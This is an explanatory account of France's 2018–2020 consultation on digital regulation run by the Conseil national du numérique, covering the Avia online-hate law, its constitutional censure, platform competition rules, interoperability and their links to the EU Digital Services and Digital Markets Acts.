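# France's National Digital Council and the 2018–2019 Consultation on New Digital Regulation

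## How the consultation was organised and what CNNum did in it

The États généraux des nouvelles régulations numériques (roughly, a national convention on new digital regulation) were a French government review of how the law should treat online platforms and other digital services. Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, launched them in July 2018. That autumn, working groups of officials, regulators, parliamentarians and academics drafted options. From January 2019, the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the government's independent advisory commission on digital questions, put those options to the public online and in workshops. CNNum published its final summary of the answers in spring 2020.

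Two EU regulations adopted in 2022 now govern many of the same issues. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online services on illegal content, transparency and the systemic risks the services create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes ex ante obligations, which apply without proof of an abuse, on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach their customers. The European Commission proposed both in December 2020, about seven months after CNNum's final summary.

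### The council in 2018

The government created CNNum by decree on 29 April 2011 and widened its remit by a second decree on 8 December 2017. The *Rapport d'activité du Conseil national du numérique 2018* (2019) lists its tasks as advising the government on making and evaluating policy, helping to prepare French positions in Europe and beyond, and publishing its own opinions and recommendations. The Prime Minister or the digital minister can refer a question to CNNum, and a majority of its members can also decide to take one up. The government may consult it on a draft law but does not have to, and its role is only advisory.

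The council has thirty unpaid members who serve for two years: ten from the digital economy, ten from research and ten from civil society. A law of August 2018 added two deputies and two senators. The Prime Minister appoints the thirty on the digital minister's proposal, according to CNNum's (2018) press release on its new membership. In other documents of the period, including CNNum's own activity report, the minister alone appoints them. Either way, the minister who commissioned the consultation had also chosen the people who would run it. The council had a secretariat of only nine in December 2018, three of them interns, and an operating budget of just €95,208 for the year.

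Mahjoubi knew the council from the inside. He had presided over it from 2016 until he joined Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in early 2017. In December 2017 the government named a new membership under the investor Marie Ekeland, then asked within days for changes after a political row over one member, the journalist and anti-racism campaigner Rokhaya Diallo. Ekeland resigned and most of the other members left with her. Replacements came only at the end of May 2018, with Salwa Toko, the founder of an association for gender parity in computing, as president. The entrepreneur Gilles Babinet became vice-president in July. The new members held their first plenary on 4 July and took the États généraux as their first piece of work, three weeks before the official launch. (The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, whose name adds artificial intelligence to the old title,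 succeeded CNNum in 2025, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique*.)

Although its members were new, CNNum had run consultations like this before. It held a nationwide one on digital policy in 2014–2015, and CNNum (2015) concluded from its consultations up to then that some platform practices are hard to establish objectively, for instance when a developer depends on a technical interface that the platform keeps changing. Another consultation, on trust in platforms, ran from 10 October to 17 November 2017. CNNum's *Lancement de la consultation sur la confiance à l'ère des plateformes numériques* (2017) names four priorities: content moderation, discrimination by algorithms, users' control over their data, and the dependence of other businesses on platforms. Visitors could mark a proposal "agree",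 "mixed" or "disagree" and attach arguments for or against. CNNum intended to give the government a report in early 2018, by which time most of its members had resigned. The États généraux returned to much of the 2017 agenda.

### From the launch to the final synthesis

Mahjoubi presented the plan to the cabinet on 25 July 2018 and convened the working groups the next day. The reasons, according to the cabinet communiqué, *Conseil des ministres du 25 juillet 2018* (Présidence de la République, 2018), were that earlier rules had come piecemeal or late, in reaction to particular events, and that France wanted a framework that would last a decade. The work was to take six months, with a first report before the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting that Paris hosted in November, and proposals for the European debate in early 2019. Europe was the main audience from the start, and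 CNNum described the priority as contributing to the work programme of the next European Commission, with national initiatives only "by exception".

CNNum's first contribution was an online forum, open from 19 September to 25 October 2018. The Secrétariat d'État chargé du numérique (2018), Mahjoubi's office, announced in *Le Conseil national du numérique ouvre ce jour un forum contributif* that the posts would go to the working groups. Institutions, associations and companies were invited to take part, while the general public had to wait until the second phase.

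Four working groups met between September and November. The first dealt with economic regulation, meaning competition and relations between digital businesses. The second dealt with social regulation, chiefly the protection of people who work through platforms, and the third with "societal" regulation, which included illegal content. The fourth asked what legal and technical tools regulators needed to find out what platforms were doing. Some of the questions changed between July and January. In July, the economic question was how to keep the benefits of network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) without a model that rests on "quasi-monopolies". By January, that phrase had been dropped, and the stated aim was a model that would favour consumers, innovation, competition and the rise of European firms of global size. The societal question grew from the protection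 of people to include public order and the diversity of online content.

Many public bodies were involved, including the data protection authority (CNIL), the telecoms regulator (Arcep), the competition authority, the broadcasting regulator (CSA), the consumer and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF), the cybersecurity agency, both houses of parliament and the ministries of the interior, justice, culture and foreign affairs. CNNum worked with them by joining groups that officials led. Jean-Baptiste Gourdin of the culture ministry and Bertrand Pailhès, the general coordinator of the États généraux, ran the societal group. According to CNNum's *États généraux du numérique* (2020), seventeen public bodies took part in that group alone, alongside parliamentarians, professors, and CNNum's members and rapporteurs. CNNum therefore played a small part in shaping the options, which the government issued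 as its own text.

That text, the Secrétariat d'État chargé du numérique's *Etats Généraux des nouvelles régulations du numérique*, appeared on 14 January 2019, when the second phase opened. It consists of scenarios with short descriptions and numbered questions to the public. The same day, CNNum (2019) and the minister announced in a joint press release that CNNum would run the consultation. The formal letter of referral is dated 15 January, the day after the site opened.

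The government divided the subjects by urgency. Three were due for decisions within months, through French or European legislation or other public action:

- illegal content, where a bill on online hate was in the offing (the future Avia bill);
- competition and economic regulation, including possible special rules for "systemic" platforms, those that users and businesses can hardly avoid;
- the means of regulators, which on the consultation site became the question of an observatory to study platforms.

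Three others were medium-term subjects, which the government expected to matter most at European level: the protection of platform workers, data of general interest, and overexposure to screens.

The government asked how to make data that serve a collective interest easier to access, circulate and share. CNNum's *Synthèse de la consultation sur les données d'intérêt général* records that a member of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had led the preparatory work inside the economic group. The consultation on screens mainly concerned excessive use by children, although CNNum's *Synthèse de la consultation sur la surexposition aux écrans* also has a part on adults.

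The online consultation on the three urgent themes closed on 4 March 2019, and the other three stayed open until 15 May. CNNum added in-person events. The ministry hosted one on hateful content on 14 February, and the next day CNNum held two sets of workshops at French Tech Central, the first on competition and the observatory and the second on illegal content. CNNum's *Régulation économique des acteurs du numérique* (2019) describes the first set. Mathieu Weill, head of the digital economy service at the economics ministry, presented the government's options. CNNum then divided the participants into several groups, each with researchers, trade unionists, people from associations and representatives of French or foreign companies. Each group discussed the official proposals and suggested others. CNNum also offered a toolkit to any organisation that wanted to hold its own workshop.

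CNNum published the results in two rounds. In March 2019 it released interim syntheses on the urgent themes. CNNum's *États généraux des nouvelles régulations numériques* (2019) covers competition and the observatory, and a companion document of the same title (2019) covers illegal content. By then the deputy Laetitia Avia had already filed her bill, on 11 March, one week after the consultation closed. The final synthesis covers all six themes in more than 350 pages. Its cover is dated May 2020 and its opening notice April 2020, about a year after the last theme closed. Its two timelines disagree. One puts the working groups in January 2019 and the opening of the public consultation in March. The other, which fits the documents of the time, puts the working groups in September 2018 and the opening in January 2019.

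All these syntheses carry a notice that they summarise contributions and do not reflect the positions of CNNum or its members. *Bilan de mandature 2018*, CNNum's report on its 2018–2020 term, also separates the two. It lists the États généraux as a "consultation synthesis" among the tasks that ministers referred to the council. It lists the council's own positions on the online hate bill, the interoperability of social networks (letting users of one service communicate with users of another) and platform workers as work that the council took up on its own initiative. Two law professors on the council, Annie Blandin and Théodore Christakis, were involved in both kinds of work. The final synthesis names them among those responsible for the États généraux, and they also led the working group that prepared CNNum's position on the hate bill.

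### Who answered, and how many

CNNum published several sets of participation figures, and they do not agree.

| Where the figures appear | Themes | People | Contributions | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim syntheses, March 2019 | first three | 581 participants | nearly 700 | 2,000 |
| Final synthesis, introduction | all six | more than 500 contributors | nearly 1,000 | nearly 4,000 |
| Final synthesis, list of dates | all six | 835 participants | 965 | 2,842 |
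| Final synthesis, chapter on illegal content | illegal content only | more than 130 participants | nearly 250 | nearly 700 |

Part of the gap may be a matter of definition. If "participants" includes people who only voted, then 835 participants and a little over 500 contributors can both be right, though CNNum does not explain the terms. The votes are another matter: 2,842 and "nearly 4,000" cannot both be the total for the same consultation. The more exact set, 835, 965 and 2,842, looks like a count taken from the site and is probably the better one to use. (The interim syntheses also date the start of the consultation to January 2018, an obvious slip for 2019.)

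By any of these figures, the consultation was small. A year earlier, the online consultation for the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani's report on artificial intelligence drew 1,639 participants by CNNum's count. The 965 contributions received an average of about three votes each if the total was 2,842, or about four if it was 4,000. A few colleagues could have put a proposal at the top of the list, so the tallies are very weak evidence of how popular an idea was.

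Participants also chose to take part, and many had a direct stake. They included Facebook, Google, Apple, Airbnb and Snapchat, as well as French companies such as Orange, La Poste, Cdiscount and the search engine Qwant. The employers' federation Medef, the e-commerce federation Fevad and several associations of technology firms also contributed. Companies and their trade bodies dominate the list of named contributors on competition. The list on illegal content is more mixed and includes the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, SOS Racisme, the child protection association e-Enfance and a feminist group against online harassment, as well as the CSA and the interior ministry. Lawyers, magistrates, police officers and students also took part, and private citizens posted on the site.

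Some contributors had helped to prepare the consultation or had ties to members of CNNum. The CSA and the CNIL helped to draft the options on illegal content and then joined the debate on them. Several CNNum members had ties to organisations that contributed: Nathalie Collin was deputy chief executive of La Poste, Gaël Duval had co-founded the start-up association France Digitale, and Henri Isaac chaired the think tank Renaissance numérique. Such ties are hard to avoid in a council that recruits from the sector, and CNNum publishes its members' declarations of interests. Still, these overlaps are a reason not to treat the contributors as a public independent of the institutions that consulted them.

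A consultation of this kind is useful for collecting arguments. A small hosting provider can explain why a deadline that suits Facebook would put it out of business, and a victims' association can point out that reporting some abuses still requires a registered letter. The number of people who raise such an objection doesn't affect its merit. But the consultation cannot measure opinion, in France or even in the digital sector, so when CNNum wrote that "the majority of contributions" opposed an option, it meant the majority of those it happened to receive.

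Another weakness of the interim syntheses is that they list the contributors at the end but attribute almost nothing to them by name. The text refers to "certain participants" and "several contributors", and the quotations in the margins are unsigned. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a warning about excessive removal of content came from a platform that the rule would burden or from a civil liberties group worried about free speech.

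## Illegal content and the online hate bill

In 2019, European law classed services that carried other people's content as either publishers or hosts, and social networks fit neither description well. A publisher chooses what appears and is legally responsible for all of it, in France under rules modelled on the press law of 1881. A host only stores what its users post. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which France adopted into national law in 2004, exempted hosts from liability if they did not know a post was illegal, or removed it promptly once they knew. The directive also barred member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything they stored. Platforms could therefore wait for complaints and deal with them one at a time, a system called "notice and takedown".

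The directive predates today's social networks, and the courts had to stretch it. In 2010 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a service loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge or control of what it stores. French judges counted YouTube as a host even though it listed its most popular videos, but refused the exemption to eBay, which helped sellers describe their goods and improve their sales. CNNum reviewed these cases in its final synthesis and traced the idea of a third category to at least 2008.

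The government's three scenarios were cumulative, so France could adopt one, two or all of them. The lightest needed no new law. The state would observe what platforms did, inform the public and encourage companies to regulate themselves. A more demanding scenario would put new duties into French law, some for every intermediary, including internet access providers, and others only for the main platforms. An independent regulator would check compliance. The most ambitious would clarify the EU liability regime and eventually create a status between host and publisher, which meant reopening the 2000 directive. Officials said any rule had to guard against both the spread of illegal posts whose authors feel untouchable and private censorship by companies too large for users to avoid.

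### What contributors answered

Most contributors doubted that platforms had the legitimacy to decide what is illegal, and many wanted a judge to decide instead. They asked for more money for the courts, a specialised digital prosecutor and a simpler way to file complaints. They also wanted more people to know about PHAROS, the interior ministry's reporting site, which handled about 160,000 reports in 2018. Contributors generally welcomed self-regulation, but only as a stopgap.

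Many contributors supported new duties for platforms in French law. Anti-racist associations went furthest, asking that hosts check the identity of people who open accounts and close any account that posts racist content if its owner cannot be identified. Hosts that failed to do so would face criminal penalties, and foreign hosts would have to appoint a representative living in France. Other contributors warned that compulsory detection systems would put small platforms out of business, and a minority opposed any national rule, arguing that the internet has no borders.

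According to CNNum's *Réguler les contenus illicites et à risque* (2019), participants in the workshops of 15 February broadly agreed that judges could decide on some posts while platforms did more about others. They thought that hosts should take responsibility for removing manifestly illegal content, and that a public body should settle some of the ambiguous cases. Several pointed to German law, which gives platforms 24 hours for obvious cases and longer for the rest.

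CNNum's 2020 synthesis makes the intermediate status seem more popular than its March 2019 synthesis did. In 2019 CNNum wrote that most contributions opposed the status, because it might dilute the responsibility of publishers and would soon be out of date. In the 2020 version of the passage, CNNum no longer mentioned this majority. It reported almost as many positions for as against clarifying the EU regime, and added that those in favour of clarification broadly supported the new status, provided that it applied across Europe. Both syntheses cover the same consultation, so new answers cannot explain the change. Both statements may be true, because the 2020 count covers only the website and concerns the wider proposal to clarify the EU regime, while the earlier synthesis combined online answers with the workshops.

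One contributor proposed dropping the categories. A service's duties would instead increase with its control over content, in five steps from access providers to publishers. CNNum noted wide support for this proposal on the site. The same contributor advised against thresholds based on audience or turnover because companies can reorganise to stay below them.

### A bill before the results

The government did not wait for these answers.

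| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January | The online consultation opens |
| 12 February | Prime minister Édouard Philippe announces a law against online hate |
| 13 February | Mahjoubi publishes a ten-point plan on hateful content |
| 20 February | President Macron says that the bill will come in May |
| 4 March | The online consultation on illegal content closes |
| 11 March | Laetitia Avia files her bill |
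| 18 March | CNNum publishes its synthesis |
| 21 March | CNNum publishes its own opinion of the bill |

Philippe spoke four weeks into a seven-week consultation. Avia filed her text a week before the synthesis came out, so the synthesis cannot have shaped the bill as she tabled it, although she attended the event on hateful content on 14 February. The bill's central idea, a 24-hour limit, predated the consultation. Avia, the writer Karim Amellal and Gil Taieb, vice-president of the Jewish representative council CRIF, had proposed it in a report on racism and antisemitism online, which they gave the prime minister in September 2018. The officials who drafted the scenarios that autumn also drew on the report.

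The bill required platforms with heavy traffic in France to remove, within 24 hours of a complaint, any post that manifestly incited hatred or insulted people on the basis of race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. The CSA, the broadcasting regulator, could fine platforms that failed to do so up to 4% of their worldwide annual turnover.

### CNNum's objections and the case for the bill

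CNNum shared the bill's aim but listed ten problems with it. In its opinion of 21 March, CNNum (2019) doubted that terms such as "incitement to hatred" were clear enough for a platform to apply both quickly and reliably. Avia, Amellal and Taieb had themselves called in their report for an agreed definition of racism and antisemitism, and the bill covered much more than those two. Whether a remark is hateful often depends on context, and CNNum pointed out that this judgment traditionally belongs to a court, which is independent of both the platforms and the government.

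CNNum's most concrete objection was that the bill would lead platforms to delete posts when in doubt. A platform had only 24 hours to decide and risked a fine of 4% of its turnover if it left up a hateful post. The bill also obliged platforms to let users contest a removal, but it set no fine for breaching that duty, so a platform risked nothing by deleting a lawful post.

The opinion also identified a conflict with EU law. Under the bill, a platform would be presumed to know about illegal content as soon as it received a complaint, and the complaint would no longer have to describe the facts or give reasons. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the EU Court of Justice had held that a complaint does not automatically end a host's exemption from liability, because it may be too vague or poorly supported. CNNum feared a wave of complaints from people who simply disliked a criticism or a parody. It also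 worried about a patchwork of national laws, since Germany already had its own, and suggested a European solution.

CNNum also wanted the state to regulate the systems that spread content as well as the posts themselves, because a post's speed and reach often make it harmful. It wanted the principles of transparency and loyauté (fair and open dealing with users) to apply to these systems. It warned against measuring harm only by audience, because hateful groups could move to smaller sites. It expected the deadline to encourage automated filters, which handle context badly, and asked that platforms first produce impact studies of the filters' effectiveness and reliability. Large firms already had the software and moderators to comply, so small firms would be at a disadvantage if the state later extended the rules to them.

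The Secrétariat d'État au numérique defended the bill in its *Contribution au rapport 2020 de la CNCDH* (2022), written in 2020 for the national human rights commission's report on racism. It argued that notice and takedown was no longer enough fifteen years after France had adopted it, that people who posted hateful content enjoyed impunity, and that large platforms had to take on more responsibility. It said the bill would also help to identify those people, inform victims of their remedies, require platforms to answer complaints and let the CSA examine how platforms moderated content. In its view, the bill balanced the protection of citizens with freedom of expression. Several anti-racist associations in the consultation had also called existing law inadequate.

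CNNum conceded that the existing rules were not properly applied, but concluded that the courts needed more staff and money. That answer is weaker than its criticism of the fines. Users in Germany reported 992,039 posts on one large network in 2018, a figure CNNum later cited, and no court could rule on that many before a platform acted. CNNum asked for a fair balance between courts, regulation and self-regulation, but did not say which posts should go to a judge.

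### From the Facebook mission to the Constitutional Council

CNNum also asked Parliament to wait for the results of an experiment. Since January 2019, a team of officials and experts from several ministries and regulators had been studying how Facebook, which had volunteered, moderated hate speech. CNNum sat on the project's steering committee.

The mission submitted its report, *Créer un cadre français de responsabilisation des réseaux sociaux*, to the digital minister on 10 May 2019. It found the platforms' self-regulation insufficient and lacking in credibility. According to CNNum's summary, it proposed that an independent authority require platforms to be open about how they rank content, to be open about how they moderate it, and to take reasonable care of their users. The duty of care was a duty of means, so a platform would have to put proper systems in place but would not break the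 law each time it missed a post. The full obligations would apply only to the largest platforms, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi as digital minister, endorsed these conclusions before the National Assembly's law committee on 5 June and called for "systemic regulation". The committee nevertheless kept the 24-hour rule and extended it to further offences. On 2 July, CNNum and six other organisations, including the national bar council and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme, signed Internet Society France's open letter, *Lettre ouverte collective appelant à garantir nos libertés publiques* (2019). The signatories asked for clearer definitions and a stronger role for judges, whom platforms should be able to consult in doubtful cases. They also backed the mission's approach. CNNum's Henri Isaac chaired one of the six, the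 think tank Renaissance numérique, so the signatories were not entirely independent of one another.

The Assembly passed the bill at first reading on 9 July. France notified the European Commission of it in August. The Commission replied that the bill risked breaching the directive's rules on cross-border services, host liability and general monitoring, and that the 24-hour limit could lead platforms to remove too much content. The Senate changed the 24-hour rule to require only best efforts, and a joint committee of the two houses failed to agree in January 2020.

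CNNum did sign the appeal that followed, the *Appel collectif à préserver nos droits fondamentaux dans l'espace public en ligne* (2020), dated 16 January. It was one of twelve signatories, this time alongside La Quadrature du Net and Wikimédia France. The appeal attacked the 24-hour deadline. Deputies kept the deadline but narrowed the range of posts it covered. They also added a one-hour limit for terrorist content and images of child sexual abuse, and the Assembly adopted the final text on 13 May.

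On 18 June 2020 the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French laws, struck down both deadlines. By then each failure to remove a post within 24 hours was a criminal offence, with a fine of up to €250,000. The Council held that platforms would have to judge every reported post very quickly and without a court, even when there were many posts or the law was difficult. It found that this would encourage them to delete reported posts whether or not they were manifestly illegal, so the restriction on free expression was neither necessary nor proportionate. It rejected the one-hour rule because the administration alone decided what was illegal, and a platform had no time to obtain a court ruling before it had to comply.

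The reasoning is close to CNNum's, but the bar council, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression and others had made similar arguments. Some smaller parts of the law survived, including an observatory of online hate at the CSA and a specialised prosecutor's office in Paris, which many contributors had wanted.

### What France asked of Brussels

While ministers defended the 24-hour rule in Parliament, an interministerial group was preparing a different position for the Digital Services Act. France sent the Commission several texts in the first half of 2020, including position papers and answers to public consultations. In *Paquet « Digital Services Act »* (2020), a note of 25 June on the Commission's preliminary impact assessment, the French authorities no longer mentioned the 24-hour rule. They wanted platforms to remove manifestly illegal posts "promptly", under a judge's oversight,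 and a regulator to punish systemic failures.

| France's position | Consultation | CNNum's opinion | Facebook mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of means under an independent regulator | Many wanted binding duties but disagreed about the regulator | Partly: regulate systems as well as posts | Yes, its main proposal |
| A judge's control over removals | Yes, a frequent demand | Yes | Not one of its main proposals |
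| New duties matter more than a new liability regime | Split | Took no position on reforming the regime | Yes, in effect |
| Rules for harmful but legal content | Some wanted the law on "grey" content clarified | No: feared a pretext for censorship | Not one of its main proposals |
| More power for the countries where users live | Divided between French and EU action | No: preferred harmonisation | Yes |
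| Advance filtering of marketplace listings | Yes, from opponents of counterfeiting | Cautious about automated filters | Outside its subject |

The French position most closely matches that of the Facebook mission, especially in its choice of duties of means. The mission's influence is plausible, since the digital minister had endorsed its report a year earlier, but the French authorities did not cite the mission, CNNum or the consultation. The ruling of 18 June cannot fully explain the change either, because work on the French position had begun months before. After the ruling, the Secrétariat d'État au numérique considered a new French law along the same lines, with administrative fines instead of a criminal penalty for each post a platform failed to remove.

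France got much of what it wanted in the DSA, which keeps the host's exemption and the ban on general monitoring, and adds duties that depend on the type and size of the service. Each year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression. They must examine how their recommendation and moderation systems affect these risks, take measures to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. What counts as illegal still depends on national as well as EU law, as it did in the Commission's proposal, which *Le Digital Services Act* (Hoffmann, Kullas and colleagues) analysed. But the DSA also contains a "Good Samaritan" clause, which France had opposed. Under this clause, platforms do not lose their exemption for voluntarily looking for illegal content.

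### One doubtful post under both sets of rules

Suppose a platform with a turnover of €50 billion receives a complaint about a post, and its lawyers think there is a 10% chance the regulator would find it manifestly illegal. Removing the post would cost the platform perhaps €1 in lost advertising and staff time.

Under the Avia bill as tabled, the maximum fine was 4% of turnover, or €2 billion for a platform with a turnover of €50 billion. The CSA had to consider how serious and how repeated the failures were, so it would not have imposed that sum for one post. But a fine of even a hundred-thousandth of the maximum would be €20,000, and a 10% risk of that fine has an expected cost of €2,000. Deleting the post costs €1 and carries no fine, so on these assumptions the platform should keep it only if the risk is below one in 20,000, even though the post is probably lawful. The CSA might well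 have ignored isolated mistakes, but a large platform makes thousands of such decisions, and repeated failures counted against it.

The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since 25 August 2023 and to the others since 17 February 2024, according to economie.gouv.fr's *Le règlement sur les services numériques entre en vigueur* (2024). Its maximum fine is higher, at 6% of turnover, or €3 billion here, but it applies to breaches of the platform's duties, such as failing to handle complaints carefully, and not to a single wrong decision. If only a detailed legal examination could show that the post is illegal, the complaint alone does not give the platform the knowledge that would end its exemption from liability. The platform can review the post, keep it and tell the complainant why, with almost no risk of a fine. If it deletes the post, it must give the author reasons and a free appeal,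 and neglecting those duties also carries a fine of up to 6% of turnover.

Platforms still face some pressure to delete posts, because a court can hold them liable for illegal posts they leave up after a clear complaint. They may also remove lawful posts under their own terms of service, as long as they apply those terms with due regard for users' rights.

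## Dominant platforms and interoperability

Users who dislike how a social network moderates posts can leave it, but their friends usually stay behind. In 2019, competition law was the main check on such powerful companies. It forbids a company to abuse a dominant position but not to hold one, and proving an abuse takes years. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own price comparison service, more than six years after opening the case. The second urgent theme of the États généraux was whether regulators needed faster tools, including rules that would apply before anyone had proved an abuse.

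### The government's options

The Secrétariat d’État chargé du numérique put forward several options that France could combine. The most modest was to improve competition law, particularly by checking more deals in which a powerful company buys a young firm that has not yet made money from its innovation. Officials planned to use PACTE, a bill on business growth that would let the government strengthen the competition authority by ordinance, without Parliament debating each measure. They wanted to coordinate the new merger checks with Germany and the UK, because founders might otherwise set up their companies there. Most contributors disliked the use of ordinances. On 16 May 2019 the Constitutional Council struck the article from the PACTE law because it had too little connection to the original bill.

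Another option was ex ante rules for a whole class of companies, such as makers of phones and operating systems, perhaps above a turnover threshold to spare small firms. The government called this "symmetric" regulation, because everyone in the class would have the same duties. It suggested four measures:

- collecting data from platforms to inform users and regulators;
- a legal principle of free choice for users;
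- a regulator with the power to settle disputes between platforms and the businesses that depend on them;
- data portability and interoperability.

"Asymmetric" regulation would apply only to a few systemic platforms. Telecoms law already works this way, requiring operators that a regulator finds powerful in a market to give rivals access to their networks. The government suggested two criteria for calling a platform systemic, namely large databases that are hard to replicate or of general interest, and market power on a European scale. The remedies it listed were access to data, interoperability and prior control of some changes to algorithms. It asked the public to complete both lists.

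### Young firms, systemic platforms and essential data

According to *L'adaptation des règles de la concurrence et de la régulation économique*, the chapter on this theme in CNNum's final synthesis, nearly 100 contributors posted almost 150 contributions, and nearly 80 people attended the workshops.

Most participants who discussed start-up purchases thought the merger thresholds were out of date. At the time, companies had to notify a merger in France if their combined worldwide turnover exceeded €150 million and at least two of them each had turnover of more than €50 million in France. If a large platform paid €500 million for a start-up with millions of users and €2 million in revenue, only the buyer would meet the €50 million threshold, so the French competition authority would not review the deal.

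A group of students suggested a price threshold of €200 million, which would catch this purchase. They also suggested requiring notification when just one of the companies made more than €50 million in France, which would catch this purchase but also almost every other purchase by a large company. Their third idea was to estimate the turnover the start-up would have reached on its own some years later, which the buyer and regulator could dispute at length. Some law professors went further and proposed that the authority presume such purchases harmful unless the buyer proved a benefit to competition.

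Other contributors wanted the French competition authority to be able to review deals after they had gone through. CNNum's syntheses call this the German model, which seems to be a mistake, since Germany's 2017 reform added a threshold based on a deal's price. The authority had raised the idea of later review in June 2018, citing Sweden, the UK and the United States.

Opponents replied that an early sale can help a young firm, and that preventing lawful purchases would hurt the economy. The prospect of a sale does attract founders and investors, but a price threshold would only let the authority review deals, without forbidding any. A presumption of harm would be more likely to deter buyers. The Conseil d'analyse économique, a group of economists who advise the prime minister, also concluded that waves of start-up purchases reduce competition. Review does not guarantee a good decision, however.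 The European Commission reviewed and cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, then fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information about whether it could match the two services' accounts.

One proposal would give the state a share of the profit when a start-up that had received state aid was sold. That share would equal the proportion of public money in the start-up's initial funding. If a quarter of the funding was public and the profit was €40 million, the state would receive €10 million. Repaying only the original aid would cost a large buyer too little to matter.

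Contributors were more divided over special rules for systemic platforms. CNNum's March 2019 synthesis described two camps. The first argued that some companies control how other businesses reach their customers, often at several levels at once, including devices and cloud services, data, and visibility on sites with large audiences. The second preferred to regulate each sector separately, because Uber competes with taxis and Airbnb with hotels, and a single set of rules would ignore the difference. One participant said there is no digital sector because everything is digital. The final synthesis also records that some contributors rejected all ex ante rules as redundant.

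Supporters of special rules disagreed about whom to regulate. At the workshops, CNNum heard proposals based on size, market share, use of algorithms and weight in the economy, and reported that there was clearly no consensus. Its final synthesis nevertheless suggested that a "balanced solution" could combine asymmetric rules for large platforms with some sectoral rules. CNNum presented this as a conclusion from the contributions, but it credited no contributor with the idea, which reads more like the council's own compromise.

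Platforms do very different things, as supporters of a sector-by-sector approach pointed out. That is a stronger argument against uniform remedies than against having special rules at all, because a regulator could designate both an app store and a social network as systemic and still give them different duties.

Some contributors proposed regulating "essential data" instead of deciding which platforms were systemic. They borrowed from a competition law doctrine under which a dominant company may have to share a resource if rivals cannot operate without it and cannot reproduce it at reasonable cost. The French competition authority had already taken a step in this direction in 2014, when it ordered the energy company GDF Suez to give competitors access to part of its customer file. The contributors suggested that platforms share essential data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms,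 as holders of some patents must, or give it to public bodies that would redistribute it in aggregate form.

Others feared for personal data and business secrets. The proposals were also very broad, covering consumers' behavioural data and even any "enormous volume" of data. The legal test is whether data are indispensable to a rival, and a small technical file may meet it when a huge database does not. Data needed for interoperability, which were also on the list, fit the doctrine much better.

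### Leaving one network for another

Businesses that took part mostly welcomed interoperability. Some contributors wanted the law to require open standards such as ActivityPub, which lets separate social networks exchange posts much as email providers exchange messages. CNNum took up the idea in its July 2020 study, *Concurrence et régulation des plateformes*, led by Annie Blandin and Henri Isaac. The study cites the consultation as one of the places where the idea had come up.

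Suppose that Claire leaves network A, where she has 200 friends, for network B, which only ten of them use. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) she has a right to data portability, so she can obtain a copy of the data she gave A, such as her photos, and transfer it to B. The other 190 friends remain out of reach. Interoperability would let her deal with them from B, and CNNum distinguished three forms of it, which regulators could combine:

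1. **The social graph.** Claire would keep her list of connections when she joined B and would not have to rebuild it.
2. **Instant messaging.** She could send messages from B to friends on A and receive their replies.
3. **Content.** She could read her friends' posts on A without an account there. In more demanding versions she could also publish on A, or comment on and react to posts.

No one CNNum interviewed supported making every function interoperable. The interviewees also preferred a common protocol to opening one platform's existing technical interfaces, because other platforms would then depend on an interface that the first one designed.

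CNNum thought interoperability could weaken network effects and give users more choice, but it doubted that many people wanted it, since users often have accounts on several networks and use each for something different. CNNum also worried about privacy, because personal data would have to circulate between companies. If a user with 200 friends shared her social graph with another platform, that platform would receive information about all of them, though most never chose to deal with it. Messaging would expose less, since the other platform would only need to handle her exchanges with the people she writes to.

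CNNum also doubted that interoperability would always help small networks compete or suit their plans for innovation. A common standard could, for example, make it harder for a small network to stand out with new features. But everyone CNNum interviewed agreed that any duty to interoperate should fall only on the largest networks. If small networks remained free not to connect, the duty would be more likely to achieve little than to harm them.

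CNNum was cautious about requiring interoperability and wanted the government to examine the effects of data portability first. If the government still wanted a requirement, it should apply only to systemic social networks and form part of a wider European reform. CNNum would identify these networks using both quantitative criteria, such as user numbers and market share, and qualitative ones, such as holding essential data or affecting users' cognition. It recommended a minimal duty covering either messaging or the reading of posts. National regulators would have some freedom in applying it, and platforms could settle details by agreement, as telecoms operators do.

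La Quadrature du Net had asked for much more in its *Proposition pour assurer l'interopérabilité des grandes plateformes en ligne* (2019), a draft amendment to French law. Large platforms would have to let their users exchange information with outsiders as easily as with each other. For Claire, that would cover messages and most of what she used to do on A. France would act without waiting for Europe. In *Le rapport du CNNum sur l'interopérabilité pour les GAFA*, the network engineer Bortzmeyer (2020) described how hard it is to persuade people to leave Facebook for free, decentralised networks.

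The advice to study portability first is the weakest part of CNNum's case. Contributors had already pointed out that portability leaves social ties behind, and the GDPR's right to portability had applied since May 2018. If a study found that few people used this right, the reason could be that few wanted to switch or that switching was pointless without their friends. CNNum had better reasons for preferring a European duty that began with messaging. La Quadrature's version would have required a platform to pass on posts meant only for friends, and a French rule would have covered only part of a network that operates across borders.

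### France's position on gatekeepers

French regulators moved towards ex ante rules during the same period. The competition authority at first urged caution about rules aimed specifically at digital companies, but in February 2020 it proposed a legal definition of "structuring" platforms, a term close to "systemic", and new powers over them. The authority would be able to order a platform to change its conduct, case by case, and require notification of purchases below the merger thresholds. The telecoms regulator, Arcep, wanted the definition to include operating systems and app stores. It published a note on the definition in December 2019 and one on remedies in September 2020 (Arcep, 2020).

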